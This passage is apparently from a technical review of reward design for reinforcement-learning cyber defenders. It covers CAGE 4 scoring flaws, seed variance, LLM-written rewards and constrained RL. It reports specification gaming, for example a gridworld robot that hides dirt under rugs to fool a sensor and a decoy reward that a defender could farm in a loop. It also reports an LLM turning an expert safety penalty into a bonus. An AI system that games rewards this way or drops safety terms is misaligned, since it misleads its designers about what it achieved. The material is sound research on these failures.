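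The simulator also deducts 1 point for every restore. The documented reward tables omit this deduction, although *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Network Defense* (2024), which introduced one of the audited defenders, mentions a penalty for restoring. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (2023) shows that the organisers included the deduction in the published formula for CAGE 2. A comment in the CAGE 4 code describes it as a flat penalty for the machine's downtime. But the reward already deducts points when employees cannot work because their machine is being restored, so the reward can count the same interruption twice.

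The charge for restores makes up a large part of the score. Rice and colleagues tested the two defenders whose trained agents are public, KEEP and H-MARL Expert. KEEP ordered 77.46 restores per episode and scored −187.32, so the charge accounted for 41.4 per cent of its loss. H-MARL Expert ordered 37.20 and scored −136.43, so its share was 27.3 per cent. The difference in restores accounts for about 40 of the 51 points between them. Without the charge, the same behaviour would have scored −109.9 for KEEP and −99.2 for H-MARL Expert, and the scores of two identical copies of KEEP can differ by more than that.

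Whether H-MARL Expert is clearly the better defender therefore depends mostly on the penalty for a restore. A 1-point penalty may be reasonable, but someone who reads only the documented tables would attribute the whole gap to work, services and attacks.

### Charges for actions that never happen

In CAGE 4, a restore takes five steps, and an agent cannot start another action until the restore has finished. The simulator silently drops any order sent to the agent during that time, which the maintainers consider intended behaviour. But if the dropped order was a restore, the simulator still deducts the point. The documented observations do not show whether an agent is busy, so a defender that relies on them has to track its own actions.

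KEEP and H-MARL Expert avoid the problem because their code reads the busy signal from elsewhere in the simulator. Rice and colleagues switched off this check to measure its value. H-MARL Expert then sent an average of 145.98 restores per episode to busy agents, and its score fell by exactly that number of points, from −136.43 to −282.41. In all 100 episodes, the simulator carried out the same actions as before, so the defence itself had not changed.

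KEEP lost 99.58 points in the same test, again almost entirely because of the charge. An agent trained without the busy signal would receive penalties for restores that never happened, which could make it harder to learn when restoring is worthwhile. Rice and colleagues point out this risk but did not train such an agent on the documented observations. The fault cannot have affected the CAGE 2 results, because every action there finishes in one step.

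### Variation from a fixed policy

A trained policy often assigns a probability to each action, and the program draws one at random. The official CAGE 4 test fixes the seed of the environment but not the seed for these draws, so running the same agent twice on the same 100 scenarios gives two different scores. *Let's Play Again* (2019) had already studied how the scores of individual trained agents vary in Atari games, separately from differences between training runs.

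Rice and colleagues ran KEEP four times on the same scenarios and split the variance of its episode scores into two parts. Differences between scenarios had a standard deviation of 21.03 points. Repeated attempts at the same scenario had one of 59.39. The share of variance that comes from the policy's own draws is

59.39²/(59.39² + 21.03²) ≈ 0.889

or 88.9 per cent, with a confidence interval of 71.6 to 99.8 per cent. One different action early in an episode can change what the attacker and the employees do afterwards, so small random choices can lead to very different totals. A few episodes contribute much of this variation. Without the five most variable ones, the share is 72.0 per cent.

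Averaging over 100 episodes reduces the noise but does not remove it. KEEP's four averages ranged from −198.4 to −183.5, a difference of 14.9 points between identical policies. The top two entries on the official leaderboard are only 4.65 points apart. If their scores vary as much as KEEP's, each entry would need about 2,900 test episodes to give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of that size. Extra test episodes take little compute compared with training, so this variation is easier to reduce than variation between training runs.

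### Variation from retraining

Testing an agent on more episodes does not show how another training run would have turned out. Rice and colleagues therefore retrained KEEP from scratch, after fixing its published training program, which left some random choices unseeded and started every update from the same scenarios. They trained three agents with different seeds for 2,000 updates each, the point at which improvement stops according to a comment in the program. The table compares these agents with the released one, each tested four times on 100 episodes.

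| KEEP agent | Average score | 95 per cent interval for repeated tests |
|---|---|---|
| Released | −191.34 | −202.61 to −180.07 |
| Retrained, run 1 | −316.72 | −339.08 to −294.35 |
| Retrained, run 2 | −218.71 | −234.04 to −203.38 |
| Retrained, run 3 | −189.97 | −192.39 to −187.56 |

The best and worst retrained agents scored 126.7 points apart, about two and a half times the gap between KEEP and H-MARL Expert. A researcher who trained only one agent could have reported a successful replication if it was the third, or a score far below the published one if it was the first. Part of the spread may reflect how fast the agents learned, since the first and third runs were still improving when training stopped.

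Each interval in the table describes repeated tests of one trained agent, so it does not measure this spread. The interval for the third run is probably too narrow, because its four test scores happened to be unusually close together.

Another test shows that the result from a single seed can be misleading. The published program generates 25 episodes for each update but learns from only five of them. Rice and colleagues changed it to learn from all 25 and stopped training when it had used the same total number of episodes as the published version. The score improved by 62 points with the first seed but showed no detectable change with the second.

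They also trained KEEP with and without its check for busy agents. With the check, the program skips the steps on which an agent is busy and adds any reward from those steps to the agent's next decision. Without it, the agent makes a decision at every step and is penalized for restores that the simulator drops. The table shows averages over four seeds, with the check on in every test.

| Updates | Trained with the check | Trained without the check |
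|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2210.5 | −997.7 |
| 200 | −718.2 | −863.7 |
| 300 | −538.9 | −703.7 |
| 400 | −457.8 | −707.6 |

The agents trained without the check were ahead for all four seeds after 100 updates, but behind for all four from 200 updates on. Stopping at 100 updates would have led to the opposite conclusion, however many seeds were used.

These four seeds also show why researchers should not treat test episodes as independent evidence about a training method. From 200 updates on, 100 test episodes showed a clear difference between each pair of agents in all 12 comparisons. But even if neither training method were better, all four seeds would favor the same one by chance one time in eight. At 400 updates, the interval for the average difference across seeds included zero, running from −0.4 to 500 points.

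All this evidence comes from one simulator, two defenders and a handful of training seeds, and only KEEP was retrained. The audit also did not compare reward functions. It shows that retraining can matter far more than resampling, but the size of the effect may be quite different for another algorithm or simulator.

### How many runs a comparison of rewards needs

Let σ_run be the standard deviation between training runs and σ_ep the standard deviation between one agent's episodes. If a researcher trains n agents and tests each on m episodes, the variance of the overall average is roughly

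σ_run²/n + σ_ep²/(nm)

For KEEP, σ_ep is about 63 points, and σ_run, estimated from the three retrained agents, is about 66. Testing one agent on 100 episodes therefore gives a standard error of 67 points. Testing it on 10,000 episodes barely changes that figure, but training ten agents reduces it to 21.

The number of runs needed for each reward follows from the smallest difference Δ that the researcher wants to detect. For an 80 per cent chance of finding it at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the standard formula is

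n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ_run²/Δ² ≈ 15.7σ_run²/Δ²

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for pretrained models, applies this formula to runs whose success rates have a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of runs needed. Detecting a difference of 5 points takes 16 seeds for each method, 3 points takes 44, and 2 points takes 99.

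By the same formula, the 2023 CAGE 2 study, with 15 agents per reward, could reliably detect only differences of at least about one standard deviation between runs. The 2026 study, with 25 agents per reward, could detect differences of about 0.8 standard deviations. These samples were big enough to detect the large gaps in Yawning Titan, but not small ones.

A researcher has to estimate σ_run before using the formula, and three runs are too few for that. With the estimate of 66, the formula gives 27 runs per method to detect a difference of 51 points, the gap between the two CAGE 4 defenders. But the 95 per cent interval for a standard deviation estimated from three runs is so wide that the number needed could be anywhere from 8 to more than 1,000. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) suggests a pilot of about ten seeds. If ten runs gave the same estimate, the range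 would narrow to between 13 and 90.

The number of training seeds needed also depends on the measure. In *Memory or a Clock?*, Reveron-Fonseca (2026) trained 60 agents in a small grid world and separated the effects of training seeds, maps and repeated tests. About ten seeds per method were enough to detect a 10-point difference in the final success rate. A yes-or-no verdict on whether each agent had learned the task required about a hundred, because 76 per cent of the variation in that verdict was noise from testing. The counts of optimal runs in Yawning Titan are also based on yes-or-no verdicts, but they are more trustworthy because Bates and colleagues tested each agent on 1,000 episodes.

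The statistical method can make an even larger difference. In an example from *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), one type of confidence interval needed 1,000 runs to distinguish two algorithms, while another needed 30.

### Which randomness to fix

All agents should face the same test scenarios, and the researcher should record the seed for the policy's random draws so that others can reproduce the score. But the training seeds have to vary between runs. An experiment with one fixed training seed is repeatable, but it shows only how the rewards compare for that seed.

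Researchers can still train with the same set of seeds for every reward and compare the results seed by seed. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) explains that this helps if a seed that gives a good result under one reward tends to do so under another. A correlation of 0.5 between paired results halves the number of runs needed, while a correlation of zero gives no benefit. Pairing the test scenarios helps only a little in CAGE 4, where differences between scenarios account for about a tenth of the variance.

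Comparing worst cases requires more episodes per agent as well as more agents. In a test of 100 episodes, the worst 5 per cent is only five episodes, so the CVaR of a single agent is very uncertain.

Ranking agents by the official CAGE 4 score favours those trained with that score's own penalty for a restore, as ranking by the CAGE 2 score did in 2023. Reporting the restore penalties separately from the rest of the score would show how much of the difference between agents they explain.

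### What to disclose

Rice and colleagues examined the official leaderboard and tables from four 2026 papers and found that none gave enough information for a reader to compare its scores with those in another table. They ask for five disclosures with every published score.

| Disclosure | What to report | Why it matters in CAGE 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | The exact trained agent and code version, and whether it is the released agent or a retrained one | Another group's retrained KEEP scored −202.34, which a repeated test of the released agent could also have produced |
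| Sampling and spread | How the policy picks actions, all seeds, the number of episodes, and what any stated spread measures | KEEP scored −552.22 when it always took its most likely action, compared with −187.32 when it sampled |
| Criterion and scenario | What the score counts, by which rule and in which scenario | 45.6 per cent of KEEP's restores were justified according to the simulator's own record, but 71.6 per cent according to past alerts |
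| Attacker | Which attacker the defender faced | A ranking against one attacker may not hold against another |
| Counting | Whether action counts include dropped orders, how many restores the defender ordered and completed, and whether the simulator charged for all of them | Dropped restores cost H-MARL Expert 146 points without changing its defence |

The list is meant for comparisons of finished defenders. A study of reward functions also has to report the reward used in training, the number of training runs and how it chose which version of each agent to test. For retraining in CAGE 4, Rice and colleagues also recommend stating how many network layouts the agent trained on and how the program handles steps when an agent is busy.

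## Rewards for network defence written by language models

People chose the numbers in all the security rewards described so far, but in two recent studies a language model helped choose the numbers. The method comes from robotics, where rewards written by language models often match those written by experts but sometimes repeat familiar mistakes.

### From a task description to reward code

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to write rewards for simulated robots. GPT-4 received a short description of the task and the simulator code that defines the robot's state and actions, and it returned 16 candidate rewards as program code. The system trained a policy on each candidate and scored the policy with a separate measure of success. It then sent the best reward back to GPT-4, with a record of how each term had changed during training, and GPT-4 wrote 16 revised versions.

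Ma and colleagues ran this search for five rounds and repeated it five times for each task. The resulting rewards beat those written by experts on 83 per cent of 29 tasks, even though the training settings favoured the experts' versions. However, the search needs a trustworthy measure of success, and it does not protect outcomes that the measure leaves out.

*Text2Reward*, by Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2023), revises rewards using feedback from a person, who watches a video of the trained policy and says what should change. Even without this feedback, the generated rewards did about as well as expert ones or better on 13 of 17 manipulation tasks. The feedback is useful because people leave things out of their instructions. Someone who tells a robot to open a cabinet may not mention the handle, and a robot that pulls the edge of the door may damage the furniture and itself.

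Unlike the potentials that Müller and Kudenko took from a vision-language model, these rewards carry no guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

### How generated rewards fail

In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied rewards that a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote for grid worlds. In one task, the agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. One generated reward gave 0.02 points for every step forward, so the agent walked in circles and completed the task only about 5 per cent of the time. In another task, where the agent has to avoid lava, agents trained on rewards the model wrote in a single attempt succeeded 38.2 per cent of the time, compared with 64.4 per cent for agents trained without shaping.

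The researchers also trained agents on every combination of five generated rewards and five seeds. On the key task, the choice of reward explained 96 per cent of the variance in success (confidence interval 66 to 100 per cent), and the seed explained almost none. A test of this method therefore needs several generated rewards as well as several training runs.

Letting the model revise its reward up to three times raised success on the key task from 58.3 to 97.6 per cent. Much of this gain may have come from the instructions in the revision prompts, which also listed common mistakes. Wang and colleagues then gave three models those warnings and a full description of the simulator before the first attempt. Across six comparisons, revision then made no statistically significant improvement. Rewards from the first attempts of one larger model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, already produced 99.5 per cent success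 on the key task.

Revising a reward can also do harm. In running tasks with no yes-or-no measure of success, an automatic check wrongly flagged every high reward as reward hacking, which led the language model to remove useful terms from the reward function.

### Three defender rewards in Cyberwheel

Mukherjee, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory tried a simpler version of the method in *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense*. They simulated a network of 15 machines in Cyberwheel. The attacker starts on a random machine and follows a script that ends in an *impact*, such as encrypting a system. The defender can place or remove a decoy machine, or do nothing.

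The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 a description of the simulator and a reward table based on expert advice, and asked it to make the defender more proactive. It returned a new table. They then asked for a version that still penalised placing a decoy, and it produced a second table.

| Defender's action | Expert reward | First model-written reward | Second model-written reward |
|---|---|---|---|
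| Place a decoy | −20 | +20, and +2 per step | −5, and −0.5 per step |
| Remove a decoy | −1 | −10, and −2 per step | −10 |
| Do nothing | 0 | −5, and −1 per step | −5, and −1 per step |

The defender also loses points when the attacker acts on a real machine and gains points when the attacker acts on a decoy. In the original table, the defender loses 50 points for an impact on a real machine.

The expert reward deducts 20 points for each decoy, so a decoy is worth placing only if it is likely enough to divert the attacker. A decoy that prevents a single impact saves more than 20 points.

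The defender earns +20 for placing a decoy, whether or not the decoy helps. According to the published formula, the per-step points continue for the rest of the episode. A defender that placed a decoy on each of 100 steps would collect 12,100 points before discounting, while an attacker that achieved an impact on every step would take away only 5,000. If the simulator limits the number of decoys, the defender can still place one and then remove it, which gains 12 points and leaves the network unchanged. The defender can repeat this loop to collect more points, as in the bicycle example.

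With the value of −5, placing a decoy carries the same penalty as doing nothing at first and a smaller one over time, so the defender should prefer it to waiting, even when no attacker is present. But removing a decoy carries no per-step penalty. On these numbers alone, removal has the smallest total penalty whenever more than ten steps remain, which is a strange incentive for a proactive defender. Placing a decoy is better than removing one only if the placed decoy attracts the attacker.

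### Nine rewards and one attacker

The model also wrote two new tables of points for the attacker's actions, called "stealthy" and "aggressive". Mukherjee and colleagues trained a defender for each of the nine pairings and tested it over 50 episodes of 100 steps, counting the steps before the attacker's first impact. The table shows the number of steps that this count exceeded in 95 per cent of episodes, so higher is better.

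| Defender's reward | Plain attacker | Stealthy attacker | Aggressive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 15 | 13 | 10 |
| First model-written | 11 | 13 | 12 |
| Second model-written | 11 | 18 | 15 |

The paper recommends using the expert-trained defender against the plain attacker and switching to the second model-written version against the other two. But the three attackers behave identically. Their labels refer only to how many points the defender gains or loses for each of the attacker's actions, and the researchers confirmed that those actions occurred at about the same rates in every pairing. A defender in use would therefore have no signal for when to switch. The experiment compares nine rewards against one attacker, and on these figures the best choice is the defender that scored 18.

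The stealthy and aggressive tables also penalise impacts much more heavily than the plain one, which their labels don't indicate. With ten steps left, the defender loses 50 points for an impact under the plain table, 515 under the stealthy one and 650 under the aggressive one, because both new tables add a 50-point penalty for every step after an impact. These heavier penalties may be what helped the second model-written reward. The results don't show how the defender would perform against an attacker that actually moves slowly or quietly.

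The number of steps before an impact is a sensible measure because it does not depend on any of the nine rewards, but it does not account for the number of decoys, which the expert reward was meant to limit. Against the plain attacker, the first model-written reward led to many more decoys than the expert reward, yet the attacker reached its first impact sooner.

The differences may also be due to chance. Five per cent of 50 episodes is two or three episodes, so each figure depends on a few of the attacker's fastest successes. The paper mentions neither seeds nor repeated training runs, so each figure probably comes from a single trained agent. It also tests only one generated table for each description. Mukherjee and colleagues did not give the language model the results of training with its rewards, and they leave that step to future work.

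### Advice as a small bonus

In *Ask the Expert*, Martinez, Satyam and colleagues (2026) kept the simulator's own reward and used a language model to add to it, but never to choose actions. They tested this in CAGE 2 and its predecessor, CAGE 1.

The defender trains with PPO in batches of 2,048 steps. Every ten batches, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite receives a summary of up to 20 recent moments when the attacker had just compromised another machine. For each machine, the model recommends an action, such as analysing it, removing the attacker or restoring it. When a machine is newly compromised and the defender's choice matches the main recommendation, the program adds 0.01 to the reward for that step. Related actions earn a smaller bonus. After training, the defender runs without the language model.

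A bonus for responding to intrusions could encourage the defender to allow more of them. This one should be too small to do that, since the defender in CAGE 2 loses 0.1 points for every step that an attacker has administrator access to even a user machine. However, the paper also mentions normalisation during training. If this shrinks the simulator's penalties before the program adds the bonus, the bonus becomes larger relative to them.

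The table shows average scores after 300,000 training steps. In the potential-based rewards, the potential was the negative of a threat score calculated from the defender's observations.

| Simulator and attacker | Ask the Expert | PPO alone | Best potential-based reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAGE 1, B-line | −22.3 | −25.9 | −34.4 |
| CAGE 1, Meander | −9.7 | −27.7 | −18.0 |
| CAGE 2, B-line | −17.9 | −21.5 | −24.7 |
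| CAGE 2, Meander | −28.6 | −30.4 | −34.2 |

Most of the benefit in CAGE 2 came early in training. After 100,000 steps against B-line, the guided agents averaged −61.3, compared with −89.7 for PPO alone, but by the end of training the gap was only 3.6 points. Martinez and colleagues used several training seeds but do not say how many, so the smaller differences are hard to judge. The potential-based rewards were also a weak baseline, since they ended up worse than no shaping in three of the four cases.

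It is unclear how much the language model contributed. Its first advice arrives after 20 batches, or about 41,000 steps. In CAGE 1 against B-line, the guided agents were already 36 points ahead of PPO at 50,000 steps, after about four batches with that advice. Before the advice arrived, they had received only a tiny default bonus for restoring machines or removing the attacker. The program also gives the full bonus for restoring any newly compromised machine that the model's latest advice leaves out. A fixed rule that rewards restoring newly compromised machines might work just as well, but the paper does not report a test of one.

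For comparison, Tholl, Rivest and colleagues used a language model to guide the defender's actions in CAGE 2 (*Large Language Model Integration with Reinforcement Learning to Augment Decision-Making*, 2025). Early in training, their program made the recommended action more likely and penalised the policy for departing from the advice. The guided agent reached a good policy about 4,500 episodes sooner than an unguided one. In the team's earlier tests, which used a trained agent as the adviser, reward shaping alone did not noticeably speed up training.

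### Whether generated rewards leave out safety conditions

The most direct test comes from robotics. In *DrEureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) trained a four-legged robot in simulation and then ran it on a real track. They note that searching for the highest simulated score favours rewards without safety terms, because a robot can often score higher by overexerting its motors. To test this, they ran the search with and without an instruction to consider safety.

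| Instruction to the language model | Speed in simulation | Speed on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Task and safety | 1.70 m/s | 1.21 m/s |
| Task only | 1.83 m/s | 0 m/s |

The reward from the task-only search penalised jerky movements and rotation, but it did not stop the robot from running with three feet and its hip dragging along the ground. On the real track, the robot fell on its face at the starting line. The test covers only one robot and one final reward for each instruction, and GPT-4 wrote both rewards.

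A language model can write a reward that includes safety terms but gives them the wrong weights. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) asked for a racing agent that wins while obeying the rules and showing good sportsmanship. In the main version of their system, a person commented on the best agent after each round. All 200 rewards from this version contained terms for collisions and for leaving the track, and all ten final agents stayed within the limits for both. When a language model's description replaced the human comments, only three of the ten final agents stayed within both limits. The paper does not report how many of that version's rewards contained the two terms.

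Ma and colleagues found that adjusting only the weights could make nearly all the rewards from the main version correlate almost perfectly with one that had worked well. But retraining with the adjusted weights did not always fix the behaviour. One retrained agent finished higher in races but collided more. They had also used the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient to discard poor rewards before training, but it became reliable only after about 100 comparisons between agents, and each run collected at most 40.

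In road driving, *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) reports collision rates of 0.767 and 0.930 for agents trained on two kinds of model-written reward code. These agents were baselines for the paper's own method, so the researchers may have tuned them less carefully than that method.

It is unclear whether anyone has run such a test for network defence. The closest evidence is the first Cyberwheel table. The language model had the expert table, with its 20-point penalty for a decoy, but turned that penalty into a bonus because the request mentioned only being proactive. It restored a penalty only after the researchers asked for one.

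## Keeping safety requirements out of the reward sum

A designer can state a safety requirement as a separate limit, such as at most ten decoys per episode in Cyberwheel, instead of as a penalty in the reward table. Another option is to leave the reward unchanged and adjust the trained agent's choices while it runs.

### A limit in place of a price

*Constrained reinforcement learning* gives the agent a second signal besides the reward, a cost C for each step. Let J_R(π) be the expected return of policy π and J_C(π) its expected total cost. The task is to

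maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

where d is the limit. There can be several costs, each with its own limit. A limit has units that people understand, such as restores per episode. A penalty weight has to convert restores into reward points, and the right exchange rate is hard to guess.

Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, measured how hard it is to find penalty weights that make an agent meet several requirements and still do its task well. Their agent had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90 per cent of the time, staying off lava 99 per cent of the time and almost never running out of energy. They tried seven penalty weights for each requirement, with one training run per combination. With only the first two requirements, 2 of the 49 combinations produced an agent that met both and did well at the task,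 but none of the 343 combinations did so with all three.

The most common way to solve the constrained problem is the *Lagrange-multiplier* method, which adjusts the weight during training:

1. Set the multiplier λ to a starting value, usually 0.
2. Train the policy for a while on the reward R − λC.
3. Measure the average total cost Ĵ of recent episodes.
4. Replace λ with max(0, λ + η(Ĵ − d)), where η is a step size.
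5. Go back to step 2.

Suppose the limit is 50 restores per episode and η is 0.01. If the agent averages 350 restores, λ rises by 3, so each restore subtracts 3 more points. If the average later falls to 30, λ drops by 0.2. If η is 0, λ never changes and the method becomes a fixed penalty, as Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) point out in *Position*.

A poor penalty weight makes the agent solve the wrong problem, whereas a poor step size makes training less efficient. Ramirez and colleagues demonstrated this on a classification task in which the average predicted probability of one class had to be at least 70 per cent. They tried 20 values, spread over six orders of magnitude, both as penalty weights and as step sizes. None of the weights came within a percentage point of the target, but 15 of the step sizes did. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a suitable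 weight. They also argue that limits make designers more accountable, because anyone can see when a designer relaxes a limit, while lowering a weight looks like routine tuning.

### Where the multiplier method struggles

Suppose a network defender can choose between two policies. The active one earns 10 points and makes 100 restores per episode, and the passive one earns 4 points and makes none. If the limit is an average of 50 restores per episode, the defender does best by tossing a coin before each episode to choose the policy, which earns 7 points and makes 50 restores on average. No fixed penalty per restore singles out this mixture. The active policy scores higher if the penalty is below 0.06 points, and the passive one scores higher if it is above that. At exactly 0.06, both score 4, and so does every mixture of them, including those that break the limit.

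The multiplier method can fail here too. While the agent is active, λ rises above 0.06 and the agent turns passive. Then λ falls until the agent becomes active again. The agent's average behaviour over training may respect the limit, but the final policy depends on when training stops. In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) give an example in which no weighted sum of rewards leads to the best policy. To solve this, they add λ to the agent's observations and keep updating it after training, so that the switching becomes part of the agent's behaviour.

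*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) states that the multiplier method is guaranteed to reach the best policy with unlimited data, because constrained problems have a "zero duality gap". That property concerns the best achievable return. In the example, it means that the smallest value of max(10 − 100λ, 4) + 50λ over all λ is 7, the same return the coin toss earns, but it does not ensure that training ends with the coin toss.

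Oscillation can also come from the multiplier update itself. In *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) write that the ideal multiplier for a fixed policy jumps from zero to its maximum as the cost crosses the limit. They replace the jump with a smooth response that can begin before the agent breaks the limit.

The limit applies only to the average. In the coin-toss example, half of the episodes have 100 restores, twice the limit. A designer who cares about single episodes has to limit the worst ones, for example through conditional value at risk (CVaR), or block the action outright.

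Roy and colleagues ran into two other failures. When they required an agent never to touch the ground, which was impossible, the multiplier λ grew without limit and training collapsed. They fixed this by bounding the multipliers. When they set five achievable requirements, the agent met all of them but never learned the task. They fixed this by also requiring the agent to reach its goal in 99 per cent of episodes.

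### Limits on restores in CAGE 4

*Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response* (Silva, 2026) used multipliers to constrain agents in CAGE 4. The limits per episode were 50 restores, 10 restores without a visible alert and 20 firewall changes. Over three seeds of 200 episodes each, agents trained on the reward alone averaged 355 restores per episode and exceeded the 50-restore limit every time. Otherwise similar agents trained with the constraints averaged 15.5 restores and exceeded that limit in 0.3 per cent of episodes.

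The unconstrained agents were unusually wasteful. KEEP and H-MARL Expert, the two defenders in the CAGE 4 audit, also had no limit but ordered only about 77 and 37 restores per episode. In addition to the multipliers, the program blocked further restores once an episode's allowance ran out, so even a poor policy could hardly exceed the limit. The stricter limit on restores without an alert may explain why the average fell so far below 50. These figures measure interruption to users, not how well the agents kept the attacker out.

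### A robot that hides the dirt

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, October 2026) describes a simulated robot on a 5-by-5 grid with four dirty squares and a bin. The robot can carry dirt to the bin, one load at a time, or cover it with a rug. The proxy reward is a cheap sensor's count of the squares that do not look dirty, and the true reward is the number of loads that reach the bin. Covering a dirty square raises the sensor's count by 1, the same as removing its dirt.

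Osei first compared two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts. The policy that covered dirt reached the maximum sensor count of 24 every time but delivered no dirt to the bin. The policy that carried dirt to the bin averaged a count of 23.9 and delivered 3.6 loads. The sensor count therefore gave almost no incentive to remove dirt instead of covering it.

Osei then trained DQN agents on a single layout. Random movement rarely earns a reward there, so Osei added potential-based shaping, with a potential that rises as the robot gets closer to its next target. An ordinary bonus for approaching the dirt or the bin might have opened a second loophole besides the one under study. Osei does not mention that the guarantee requires the potential to be zero when the episode stops after 40 steps. With the published settings, however, any leftover potential would be worth at most a few tenths of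 a point at the start of an episode.

To stop the robot from fooling the sensor, Osei defined a cost of 1 for covering a square and 1 for still carrying dirt at the last step, then multiplied this cost by λ = 2 and subtracted it from the training reward. This method is a fixed penalty because λ never changes and Osei sets no limit on the cost, although Osei describes it as constrained reinforcement learning with a fixed multiplier.

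| Final policy | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor count | 23 | 23 |
| Loads delivered | 0 | 2 |
| Squares covered | 2 | 0 |
| Reported cost | 2 | 1 |

The penalty stopped the covering, but the robot delivered only half of the dirt and never touched the fourth square. Since there was no covering, the cost of 1 means that the robot was holding a third load when time ran out, although Osei describes the policy as free of abandonment.

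The figures for the robot without the penalty are inconsistent. The count starts at 20, so a final count of 23 means that three squares stopped looking dirty, but the robot covered only two. It may have picked up a third load and never delivered it, in which case its cost was 3.

Osei also proves an exact relation between the three measures. Every load that disappears from the sensor's view raises the count by 1. By the end of the episode, the robot has either delivered it, which adds 1 to the true reward, or covered it or kept it, which adds 1 to the cost. So for any policy

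rise in sensor count = loads delivered + cost

If we ignore shaping and discounting, the training reward with λ = 2 is therefore the number of loads delivered minus the cost. With λ = 1 it would equal the true reward, and any higher value makes covering a net loss. A suitable weight was easy to find because the designer knew every way to fool the sensor and could detect each one. Osei stresses that the robot never received the true reward, but the cost supplied exactly the information that the sensor left out. If a designer overlooks a way to fool the sensor, the robot can use it without penalty.

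A hard limit would give a stronger guarantee. If the program stopped each episode or blocked the relevant actions once the cost reached K, the robot would always deliver at least the rise in the count minus K. Osei leaves this for future work.

It is also unclear how much the penalty contributed. The penalised robot trained for 800 episodes, compared with 500 for the other, and half of each of its training batches came from 20 demonstrations of real cleaning. In an earlier version, new experience overwrote the demonstrations during training, and the robot's true performance fell back towards that of the robot without the penalty. The penalty discourages covering, but the robot seems to have also needed examples to learn to deliver. Training a robot with demonstrations but no penalty would have helped separate the two effects. Osei mentions no repeated training runs, so each column probably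 describes a single agent.

### Changing a defender's priorities while it runs

Changing a limit or penalty that takes effect in training is slow, because a new priority requires training a new agent. Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026) looked for an alternative in *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping*. They used a modified CAGE 2 network with an authentication server, a database server and a front-end server. Protecting confidentiality means defending the authentication and database servers, protecting integrity means defending the authentication and front-end servers, and protecting availability means defending all three. They removed these servers from the CAGE 2 reward, so an agent trained on that reward alone is not directly rewarded for defending them.

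One way to supply a reason is to train a new agent with a bonus:

r = r_CAGE + λr_align

r_CAGE is the rescaled CAGE 2 reward, and r_align is 1 if the defender's action helps the chosen objective and 0 otherwise. The largest λ tested was 3.

The alternative keeps the trained policy π_RL and mixes it with a second policy, π_align, at run time:

π = (1 − α)π_RL + απ_align

The program scores how much each action would help the chosen objective, and π_align gives higher-scoring actions a higher probability. When the objective is confidentiality, for example, restoring the database server scores well. Setting α to 0.5 is equivalent to tossing a coin at every step to decide which of the two policies acts. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025), by members of the same team, had already used such mixing to reduce unethical choices in a set of 134 text games.

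In the adaptive version, α is 1 while the attacker is disrupting a server that matters for the objective, and 0 otherwise. The defender therefore acts only after the first disruption.

Mujtaba and colleagues trained five agents per set-up, on networks of 16, 31, 46 and 61 machines. The table shows results against an attacker that explores the network and targets the three kinds of server. The alignment score is the share of steps on which the defender chose an action that helps the objective. The resilience drop is a weighted measure of the damage to all protected servers, so a lower value is better.

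| Defender | Machines | Alignment score: confidentiality / integrity / availability | Resilience drop: confidentiality / integrity / availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus, λ = 3 | 16 | 0.90 / 0.94 / 0.89 | 0.27 / 0.55 / 0.01 |
| Bonus, λ = 3 | 31 | 0.72 / 0.89 / 0.87 | 0.31 / 0.61 / 0.02 |
| Bonus, λ = 3 | 46 | 0.55 / 0.74 / 0.06 | 0.32 / 0.62 / 0.48 |
| Bonus, λ = 3 | 61 | 0.06 / 0.21 / 0.00 | 0.35 / 0.63 / 0.61 |
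| Adaptive mixing | 16 | 0.52 / 0.52 / 0.52 | 0.28 / 0.54 / 0.08 |
| Adaptive mixing | 61 | 0.52 / 0.52 / 0.52 | 0.32 / 0.62 / 0.08 |

The original agents, with neither bonus nor mixing, had a resilience drop of 0.61 at both 16 and 61 machines.

### How far the bonus collapsed

Mujtaba and colleagues conclude that reward shaping collapses on larger networks, and by the alignment score it clearly does. However, that score favours mixing because it counts the same kind of action that π_align selects. Mixing scored 1.00 on every network with α = 1 and about 0.5 with α = 0.5, regardless of what happened to the servers.

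Measured by damage, the bonus's failure was narrower. For availability, it gave no benefit on 61 machines. For confidentiality, the agents trained with it chose a helpful action on only 6 per cent of steps, yet they prevented nearly as much damage as the adaptive defender. The defenders were also tested against attackers that go straight for the protected servers, a type none of them had met in training. Against these attackers, the bonus did better than adaptive mixing on 46 machines for both confidentiality (0.02 versus 0.18) and integrity (0.02 versus 0.14).

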